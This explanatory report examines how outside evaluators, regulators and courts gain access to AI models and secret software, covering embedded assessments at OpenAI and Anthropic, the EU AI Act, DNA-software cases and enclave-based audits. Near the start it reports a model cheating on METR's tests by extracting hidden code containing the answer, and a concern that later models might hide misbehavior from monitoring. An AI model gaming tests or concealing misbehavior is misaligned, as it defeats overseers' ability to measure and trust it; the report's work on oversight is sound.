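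GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating affected METR's estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

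METR considered neither number reliable. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend in AI and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. This is roughly what Level 1 assurance looks like in practice, because METR's independent judgment rested partly on the company's own numbers.

OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved during internal use. METR found it reassuring that the company's monitoring had caught them. It would worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR wrote that, without deep access to the company's internal systems, ordinary testing before release could not show whether this had happened.

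### The offer of employee-level access

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, reached a similar conclusion in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo objects that evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before release. By then a company's staff may have been using it for months, as in Example B. Testing the model also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy. Apollo cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and argues that final tests could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

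On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He made the offer while calling on the industry to slow down, just after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control and disclose what access the company had refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar pledge.

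Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that a company which reserves such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because no company is likely to open its files to an evaluator who could publish its training methods, and METR itself considers it reasonable for developers to check drafts for trade secrets. The harder problem is that the company decides what counts as proprietary.

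Six days after Amodei's offer, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Brundage's institute, set out its conditions in an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum demanded the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors. It also called for access to the board, freedom to publish, protection against retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialties at each company.

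Coalition members could do this work themselves, so they had an interest in asking for generous terms. But the demand for several evaluators would somewhat reduce each member's influence, because a company could no longer rely on a single friendly assessor and the evaluators could catch one another's mistakes.

Two METR reviews of Anthropic that autumn show how much access can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms agreed before Anthropic announced its plans for evaluators. They relied entirely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

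On November 5 METR published the results of a project with much wider access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

The same project examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important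 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most difficult judgment in the assessment. They know that METR made it, roughly what kind of evidence METR had, and that some of that evidence is hidden from them.

The review that Anthropic could have vetoed was published in full, while the one with far better access lost most of its best evidence to redactions. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because a company has little to redact when the evaluator has seen few of its secrets.

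### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced its program on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, after signing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two days later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

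Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, beginning in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

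OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace, but does not pay Transluce or its staff. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report. In the public version, Transluce will list the requests OpenAI approved and declined, and explain how those decisions affected its conclusions.

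Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. If the company in Example B imposed this restriction, the evaluators could find serious faults in the unreleased model and tell the board, but the public version would cover only products already on sale. There is a case for keeping a model's abilities secret before release, because they may reveal the company's plans, but the restriction covers all results, including any evidence that the company was using the model carelessly.

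The other three assignments differ considerably. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of them. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). METR can set its own priorities within that run, and the two organizations have tentatively agreed that it will also assess OpenAI's monitoring.

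Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company debug its training is different from giving outsiders an independent finding about it.

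Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit, because it starts from specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had argued for this approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo would test four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behavior, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) promised public reports from a team of six who would spend four months inside OpenAI.

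OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its findings. It may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer in Example B told the evaluators that managers had ignored a warning about the model. Under this rule, the evaluators could publish that only if the company confirmed it or they had other proof, such as an email. If the company declined to confirm it, they could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited their conclusions. The rule protects companies from gossip and misunderstandings, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working on site. Chiodo argues that auditors primarily need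 access to people, because an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

### "One part of one model's training"

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence the company's decisions during talks.

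The two statements could both be true. Meinke described what OpenAI was offering, and Chen's word "initial" suggests that the company might offer more later. Outsiders cannot check either account without the contract. OpenAI's published description partly supports both. In it, the company promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data, which left it considerable room to choose. But it also promised monitoring systems, flagged behavior and training records for the first stage, which sounds like more than one part of one model's training.

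If Meinke's account is accurate, Apollo could not properly test most of the four claims. Records from part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether models had attempted it during internal use, which an evaluator would most want to know in Example B. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, also called the access insufficient to assess the claims, in a memo quoted by Faisal. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

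The dispute was still unresolved in early December. It shows the value of letting evaluators discuss their working conditions. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, Apollo might have had to keep quiet and publish a narrow report months later, which many readers would have mistaken for a broad one. But Chen's irritation shows why an evaluator might hesitate to complain, since OpenAI decides whether Apollo gets more access and has no obligation to invite it back.

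### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, between the open letter and OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and technology executives signed an AI safety accord at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary and reports that its requirements include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

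The accord set no deadlines, but the government published some on December 3 after meeting the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed that by December 31, 2026, it would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a plan for technical controls. Each would have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and would aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

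The companies are to hire their auditors a month before their own standards are due, so the auditors may at first have no criteria to apply. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. The companies also did not agree to a deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then take years over the audit.

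Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore satisfy it with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is correct. The company in Example B could hire a firm to check only its public products without clearly breaking its promise.

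Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and found that claim plausible. If the claim is right, a company could meet those commitments while giving much less access than its own chief executive had pledged.

### Who pays and who chooses

The usual objection to private auditing is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The simplest form of this objection does not apply to METR, or to Transluce's work at OpenAI, because neither takes the company's money. But both depend on access that the company can withdraw, and an evaluator that cannot examine the newest models has much less to offer donors, prospective staff and the public. That dependence helps explain why METR was tactful in its four-company report.

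Unpaid work also seems unlikely to meet the demand. Six companies are supposed to hire auditors by the end of the year, and few organizations have done this work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would be expensive at a company with hundreds of specialists. Commercial firms will probably do much of the auditing, so payment will become an issue again.

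Evaluators face social pressure as well as financial pressure. Chiodo describes embedded auditors who get a badge and a desk, have Friday drinks with the staff, and find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every few months would probably help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

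The models may also respond differently to insiders. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models changed their behavior depending on who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to give AI company employees more cautious answers. An evaluator using a staff account in Example B might therefore get slightly more cautious answers than a customer would. The evaluator could test for this by repeating tasks under different identities.

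Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against undue influence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. At least some of these ideas are already in use, since OpenAI's pilot protocols include sections on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

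Brundage and colleagues also urge work on other ways to pay auditors but do not settle on one. For example, companies could pay into a common fund, which an independent body could use to assign an auditor to each of them. Companies would then neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. This would address the conflict of interest, whereas disclosure only makes it known. But if the fund were voluntary, a company could leave as soon as it disliked its assigned auditor.

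The proposal includes an accreditation program with several tiers and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to control quality. The nonprofit is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient. At present, a lenient AI auditor mainly risks its reputation, and redactions can make lenient work hard to recognize.

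The accounting profession has begun to adapt. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and the certification company AIUC that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Frequent retesting is an improvement on a single report. But the hardest part of auditing Example B is gaining access to the model and understanding it, and a certificate for checking ordinary business controls would not show that an auditor could do either.

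Accrediting auditors would not fix an audit whose scope is too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The group warns that badly designed assessments could do more to protect AI companies than the public. Even a thoroughly independent auditor could produce that result if its contract covered only the safest product.

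An accredited auditor would still need a company to invite it in. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving companies stronger reasons to do so. Insurers could make clear whether their policies cover harm from AI, which would give them a reason to ask how well a company controls its AI. Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, especially for defense. In Example A, the military could make an audit of the supplier a condition of the contract. The auditor would not see the strike records, but it could examine the supplier's test results and tell the command about known weaknesses before the model reached the classified network. The company in Example B is not selling its model, so a buyer's conditions would not apply to that model unless they covered the whole company. Some US states have begun to require audits by law instead.

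## Access ordered by regulators and courts

An evaluator working under contract with an AI company sees only what the company agrees to show. Regulators and judges can order the company to show more and penalize it for refusing. The company then can't choose who examines it, and it may have to persuade an official before it withholds anything. The information can still stay secret, because such orders usually require everyone who reads the files to keep them confidential. The European Union probably has the broadest power of this kind over AI models, but it has had that power for only four months. American courts have dealt with secret software for longer, mostly in disputes over DNA-matching programs.

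### The European Commission's power to demand a model

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The office may do this to check whether a company is obeying the act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a risk investigation by raising an alert.

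The Commission can then demand access to the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the most significant part of the evaluation power. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to specify what it wants and by when. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can have the same level of access as the company's own employees, which is roughly what Amodei and Altman promised evaluators in September.

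The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

The company cannot veto the outside experts the Commission appoints, but it can object that an expert is unqualified or not independent. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could make appointments difficult, because many of the people best able to test these models have recently worked with the companies that make them. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence it is willing to give up to get their expertise.

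The Commission's evaluation power took effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, and the detailed rules followed on August 10. It is unclear whether the Commission has used the power yet. Neither the article nor the rules require it to announce a demand for access or publish its findings, so the public could learn less from a compulsory evaluation than from one of METR's voluntary reviews.

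The act might not cover the model in Example B at all. It applies to models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The company has no release planned and would probably claim the exemption. The Commission might reply that engineers were using the model to write code for products on sale in Europe, which is more than research. If the company did release the model there, the Commission could demand everything the company's staff can see, but the staff would already have been using the model for months.

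### Confidentiality and the military exclusion

The AI Act's confidentiality article requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. They must request only the data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts commit to similar duties, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose security is inadequate.

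Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify each claim of secrecy and describe each redaction in terms others may read. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It may also disclose a genuine business secret if an overriding interest justifies it, after giving the owner a chance to object. Under the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the company largely decides what counts as confidential.

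The act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help police assess evidence or officials examine asylum claims. Makers of these systems must register them in an EU database, most of which is public. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are listed in a secure section, which contains less information about each system and which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. If a police force or immigration authority builds its own system, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with suitable security clearances may see them.

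A closed register gives an overseer a list to start from, though it does not inform the public. The Pentagon's inspector general asked for something similar in 2020. The European register will take a while to fill because 2026 amendments to the act postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, including registration, until December 2027.

The model in Example A would not appear even there, because the act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If the supplier also sold its underlying model to European businesses, the Commission could examine that commercial version and might find weaknesses that the military version shares. The Commission still could not ask for the strike records or question the analysts.

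### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

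Nobody in government approves the redactions in advance. The five-year rule is useful mainly after something goes wrong, when the state's attorney general could try to obtain the original and compare it with the public version. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The one part of SB 53 that applies to Example B requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state could therefore learn about an unreleased model, but the company writes the summary and the public has no right to see it. SB 53 also requires companies to report serious incidents, but it does not require an outside audit.

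*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is named for the approach behind California's SB 53. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. The law currently relies more on trust than on verification, and the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

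Three states passed laws in 2026 that go further toward audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of the bills. "Foundation" is a fair word, because only Illinois requires companies to get audited.

- **Illinois:** SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. It also sets rules on access to the results, their retention and their publication.
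- **California:** SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- **Virginia:** HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors. The coalition expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

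Illinois's law also requires developers to publish a plan covering risk assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance. An auditor checking whether the company in Example B followed its plan would have a reason to ask who had approved staff use of the model. The law makes the audit compulsory, but the company would presumably still pick the auditor, so the conflict of interest would remain. California's register could eventually help reduce that conflict if the state were willing to remove lenient firms from it.

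### New York's secret DNA program

Criminal courts have dealt with secret software for longer than AI regulators have. Several people may leave tiny amounts of DNA on a gun, and an analyst often cannot separate their profiles by eye. Some laboratories use software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if a random person did. A ratio in the trillions can be very persuasive to a jury.

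New York City's medical examiner developed one such program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017, ProPublica reported. The office blocked requests to see the source code until July 2016. Judge Valerie Caproni then ruled in *United States v. Johnson* that the code was relevant, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She issued a protective order, which lets named people examine confidential material for a particular case and forbids them to share it.

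The defense's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program dropped part of the DNA data from its calculation, without telling the user, when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, later told a New Jersey court that this hidden step tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The makers of STRmix, the commercial program that replaced FST in New York, called the step "minor and largely innocuous" and said they had rediscovered it by testing. Even if its effect was minor, the people running FST were not using the calculation they thought they were.

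The protective order prevented Adams and the lawyers from discussing the code with anyone outside the case, so other defendants whose cases had involved FST could not use the discovery. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017, more than a year after the ruling, in response to a motion in which ProPublica argued that the public had an interest in the code. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* quotes a defense lawyer, Christopher Flood, as saying that everyone who had been the subject of an FST report could now find out how inaccurate it was.

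### The terms of access in *State v. Pickett*

Access to TrueAllele, a competing program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, was harder to get. Its inventor, Mark Perlin, considers the source code a trade secret. *Innovating Criminal Justice* (Ram, 2018) describes an earlier California case in which he refused to show the code to a defense expert, even under a protective order, and the judge declined to order him to.

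Corey Pickett was charged with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, and Cybergenetics's TrueAllele software linked him to a revolver and a ski mask. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021) describes the terms on which the company offered to let his expert inspect the code. A company representative would supervise, cameras would record everything, and the expert could take only handwritten notes and would have to hand them over. The expert would automatically owe $1 million for a breach. The company later dropped the demand for the notes, but prosecutors still insisted on the automatic penalty and $3 million of liability insurance.

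TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish. He meant this as a reason not to review the code, but the appeals court took it as proof that reading the code on a screen and taking notes by hand was not a meaningful review.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2020), the trial judge in the Superior Court of New Jersey, Law Division, sided with the prosecution. He reasoned that studies had already validated TrueAllele and that even the crime laboratories using it never saw the code. The appeals court reversed his decision in February 2021, noting that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and advised on the other. Courts elsewhere had refused access 18 times, but the appeals judges called the result a "house of cards" because many of those courts relied on a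 2012 Pennsylvania ruling that itself rested on two studies by Perlin and his colleagues.

The court ordered the release of the code and related records, including test results, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order that the trial judge would write. A defendant must first show a specific need, which Adams had done by explaining what he would test and why. The court pointed to the standard order for patent cases in the federal court for Northern California as a model. That order lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic fine. Companies in those cases show their code to experts hired by direct competitors, so Cybergenetics's demands of a murder defendant were hard to justify.

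Within days, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. One of their arguments was that testing, not code review, had uncovered errors in such programs. STRmix (2021) supported this with figures from its own product. Outsiders had inspected its code three times without finding any error that affected its performance, although some errors were present at the time. Of the 14 errors discovered since release, users or staff noticed three from odd results and found the other 11 by separately recalculating intermediate steps.

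STRmix has a commercial interest in the question, but admitting that inspectors missed real errors does not serve that interest, which makes the admission more believable. The figures also show that the *Pickett* opinion is wrong where it credits independent code review with exposing STRmix's faults. FST is still the better argument for code review, because the dropped data was first discovered by reading the code.

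### What reviewers could do with TrueAllele's code

In a federal case in Pennsylvania, prosecutors used the DNA software TrueAllele to link Lafon Ellis to a handgun. *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, records that the company told the court it was unwilling to disclose the code, and that the judge ordered disclosure anyway. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that the defense first learned its experts would get a read-only iPad, then won an electronic copy they could run and test.

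In *Litigating DNA Software Panel*, Matthews (2022) describes the two computers that she and the other defense experts received to examine TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. The first had a working copy of the program, but they could not see its internal steps. The second had the source code, which they never managed to run. Some files were missing, the folder structure was gone, there were no instructions for building the program, and the company did not normally build it on that computer's operating system. She compares the first computer to a car whose hood will not open and the second to a pile of parts from a dismantled car.

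The experts therefore could not tell whether the working copy came from the code they were reading, much as the inspectors in Banbury could not match Huawei's source code to its equipment. They also wanted to follow the program step by step as it processed Ellis's data, because an error might affect one sample and not others. One of the prosecution's experts agreed that the material did not show which parts of the code had handled that data. Matthews was working for the defense, but she listed the missing pieces specifically enough that the other side could easily have refuted her if she were wrong.

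Ellis pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on what the experts had found. His case then hurt another defendant, Hunter Anderson. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the use of TrueAllele against Anderson without disclosure of the code. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, noted that one of Anderson's experts had reviewed the code for Ellis but had identified no specific flaw from that review. Anderson's lawyers had not asked for relief from the protective order in Ellis's case so that the expert could present such a flaw.

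The defense experts' silence is weak evidence that the code is sound. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, Perlin writes that they had inspected it for a week. At his own rate of ten lines an hour, one person working a 40-hour week would read about 400 of the 170,000 lines.

The court had better reasons for its decision. Anderson's side already had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on. Cybergenetics had also run five other programs on the same evidence. Bove wrote that each gave a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's 11.5 trillion, but the ratios listed in Perlin's article range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five pointed toward Anderson, but the lowest was about seven billion times smaller than TrueAllele's. Perlin describes the two programs that agreed most closely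 as the most powerful, and the others may extract less information from the data. Still, a comparison like this supports the direction of TrueAllele's result much better than its size.

### *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a secret scoring method that the defense had not examined. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. The company would not disclose how the program weighed its inputs, and Loomis argued that this denied him due process.

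The court disagreed, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges that the method was a trade secret and that studies had raised questions about how the program treated minority offenders. It also said the score could not be the deciding factor.

Such a warning to be careful gives a judge little to act on, because it does not help determine whether a particular score is too high. The review of FST, by contrast, found a measurable fault despite its delays. Outsiders could still check some aspects of COMPAS without access to its method. ProPublica obtained thousands of scores from a Florida county and compared them with later arrests to calculate error rates for different groups.

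Both approaches depend on someone having a reason to examine the system. A defense expert is much less likely than a company's regular auditor to be lenient with the company. The expert may exaggerate a small flaw, but an opposing expert can correct that in court. However, this scrutiny starts only when prosecutors use the software against someone whose lawyers can afford to seek access, and a guilty plea can end it before anyone reports a result. Nobody has been charged with a crime based on the model in Example B, so no defendant could ask to inspect it.

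In Example A, a protective order would probably not be enough. If relatives of people killed in a strike sued, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Judges sometimes dismiss a case that cannot proceed without that evidence. Criminal defendants have somewhat more protection, because a 1980 law lets judges approve summaries of classified evidence and dismiss charges if a fair trial is impossible without the original.

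### What source code leaves out

A programmer wrote the hidden step in FST as a rule, so an expert could find it in the source code and explain what it did. A large language model has source code too, but most of that code is for training or running the model. The weights, which nobody wrote by hand, contain what the model has learned.

Suppose the model in Example A ranks a school near the top of its list. An expert reading the source code might make a valuable finding, such as that a filter for protected sites fails when the school's name is misspelled. But if the model had misclassified the school as a barracks, the code would not show why. The expert would need to run the same version on the same reports, change one detail at a time, and see which changes moved the school down the list. The expert could do this with the weights, although Sheshadri and colleagues found that access to a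 model's internals helped their AI investigator only modestly.

An auditor with reliable records of what stood at each location could also test the model and count its mistakes, because a building either is a school or is not. DNA software can't be tested this way because there is no true value to compare its likelihood ratios with, which is one reason the *Pickett* court wanted experts to read the code.

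A court order that copied the words "source code" from the DNA cases could therefore give an expert very little. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, and the Commission's July regulation added them. For Example B, an order should also cover the instructions and settings that accompany each request, the company's test results, its records of failures, and the training data. Because of what happened in *Ellis*, the order should require a copy that runs and some proof that the engineers are using the same one.

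## Running the audit inside a secure enclave

The defense experts in *Ellis* could not tell whether the program on one computer came from the source code on the other. For an AI model, a secure enclave can provide that kind of evidence without showing the auditor the weights. An enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted in memory and is designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering them. Ordinary processors have offered enclaves for years, but large AI models run on graphics chips (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer one.

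### A test in which neither side shows its secrets

Suppose the company in Example B lets a nonprofit test its unreleased model for hacking ability. The company will not hand over the weights, and the nonprofit will not hand over its questions in case the company trains on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe similar ways to run the test anyway. The main steps are:

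1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test and on what may leave the enclave, such as the share of hacking tasks the model completed. The nonprofit can write its part of the program using a dummy model with the same interface.
2. One side supplies or rents a machine and starts the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes using secrets that its manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
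3. Each side checks the attestation for itself. It confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that nobody is replaying an old statement, and that every hash matches the agreed software.
4. The attestation includes an encryption key that the enclave has just created. The company uses it to send the weights and the nonprofit uses it to send the questions, and only the enclave can decrypt either.
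5. The program puts the questions to the model and releases the agreed results. It can also release a signed record containing the hashes of the model, the questions and the test program. The enclave then shuts down, which destroys its keys.

The third step works only if people know which software a hash belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical file, which the inspectors of Huawei's equipment could not do. The chip's firmware is closed, so both sides must trust the manufacturer for that layer.

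Secret code is a harder problem. The program that runs the model may reveal how the company designed it, and the nonprofit may want to hide how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers. A company hosting the test could therefore end it early, though the nonprofit would notice.

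### What the signature proves

If everything works, the signed record establishes that a genuine chip started the agreed software, and that the software processed files with particular hashes and produced a particular result. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes enclaves for AI tools that help score research proposals, but cautions, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision."

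The enclave's signature also does not certify that the test was good. If the nonprofit's hacking tasks are too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, the score will be useless even though the signature on it is valid.

The company also chooses which model to load. In Example B it could submit an earlier version that is worse at hacking, and the attestation would correctly give that version's hash. The signature provides no information about other machines, so the company could be running a hundred more copies of the model, or a stronger one, outside any enclave.

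The enclave's output affects how much the nonprofit can learn. Schnabl and colleagues release a single overall result, which protects the model well but can hide a faulty test. In their own trial, a model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, or 57.4% when they excluded answers their software could not parse. An auditor who received only the first figure might mistake formatting errors for gaps in the model's knowledge.

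### Linking the tested model to the one in use

Schnabl and colleagues also designed a way to check that users are getting the model that passed the audit. The first enclave publishes the signed audit result in a public log. The company then serves the model to users from a second enclave, which computes the hash of the weights, compares it with the hash in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signature covering the model's hash, the user's question, the answer and the audit result.

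This link holds only if the model runs in an enclave every time somebody uses it and the user's software checks the signatures. A company using ordinary servers could publish the correct hash and serve a different model. In Example B, the engineers' copy would have to run in an enclave, and their coding tools would have to reject unsigned answers. Even then, an engineer could use a different model through another tool.

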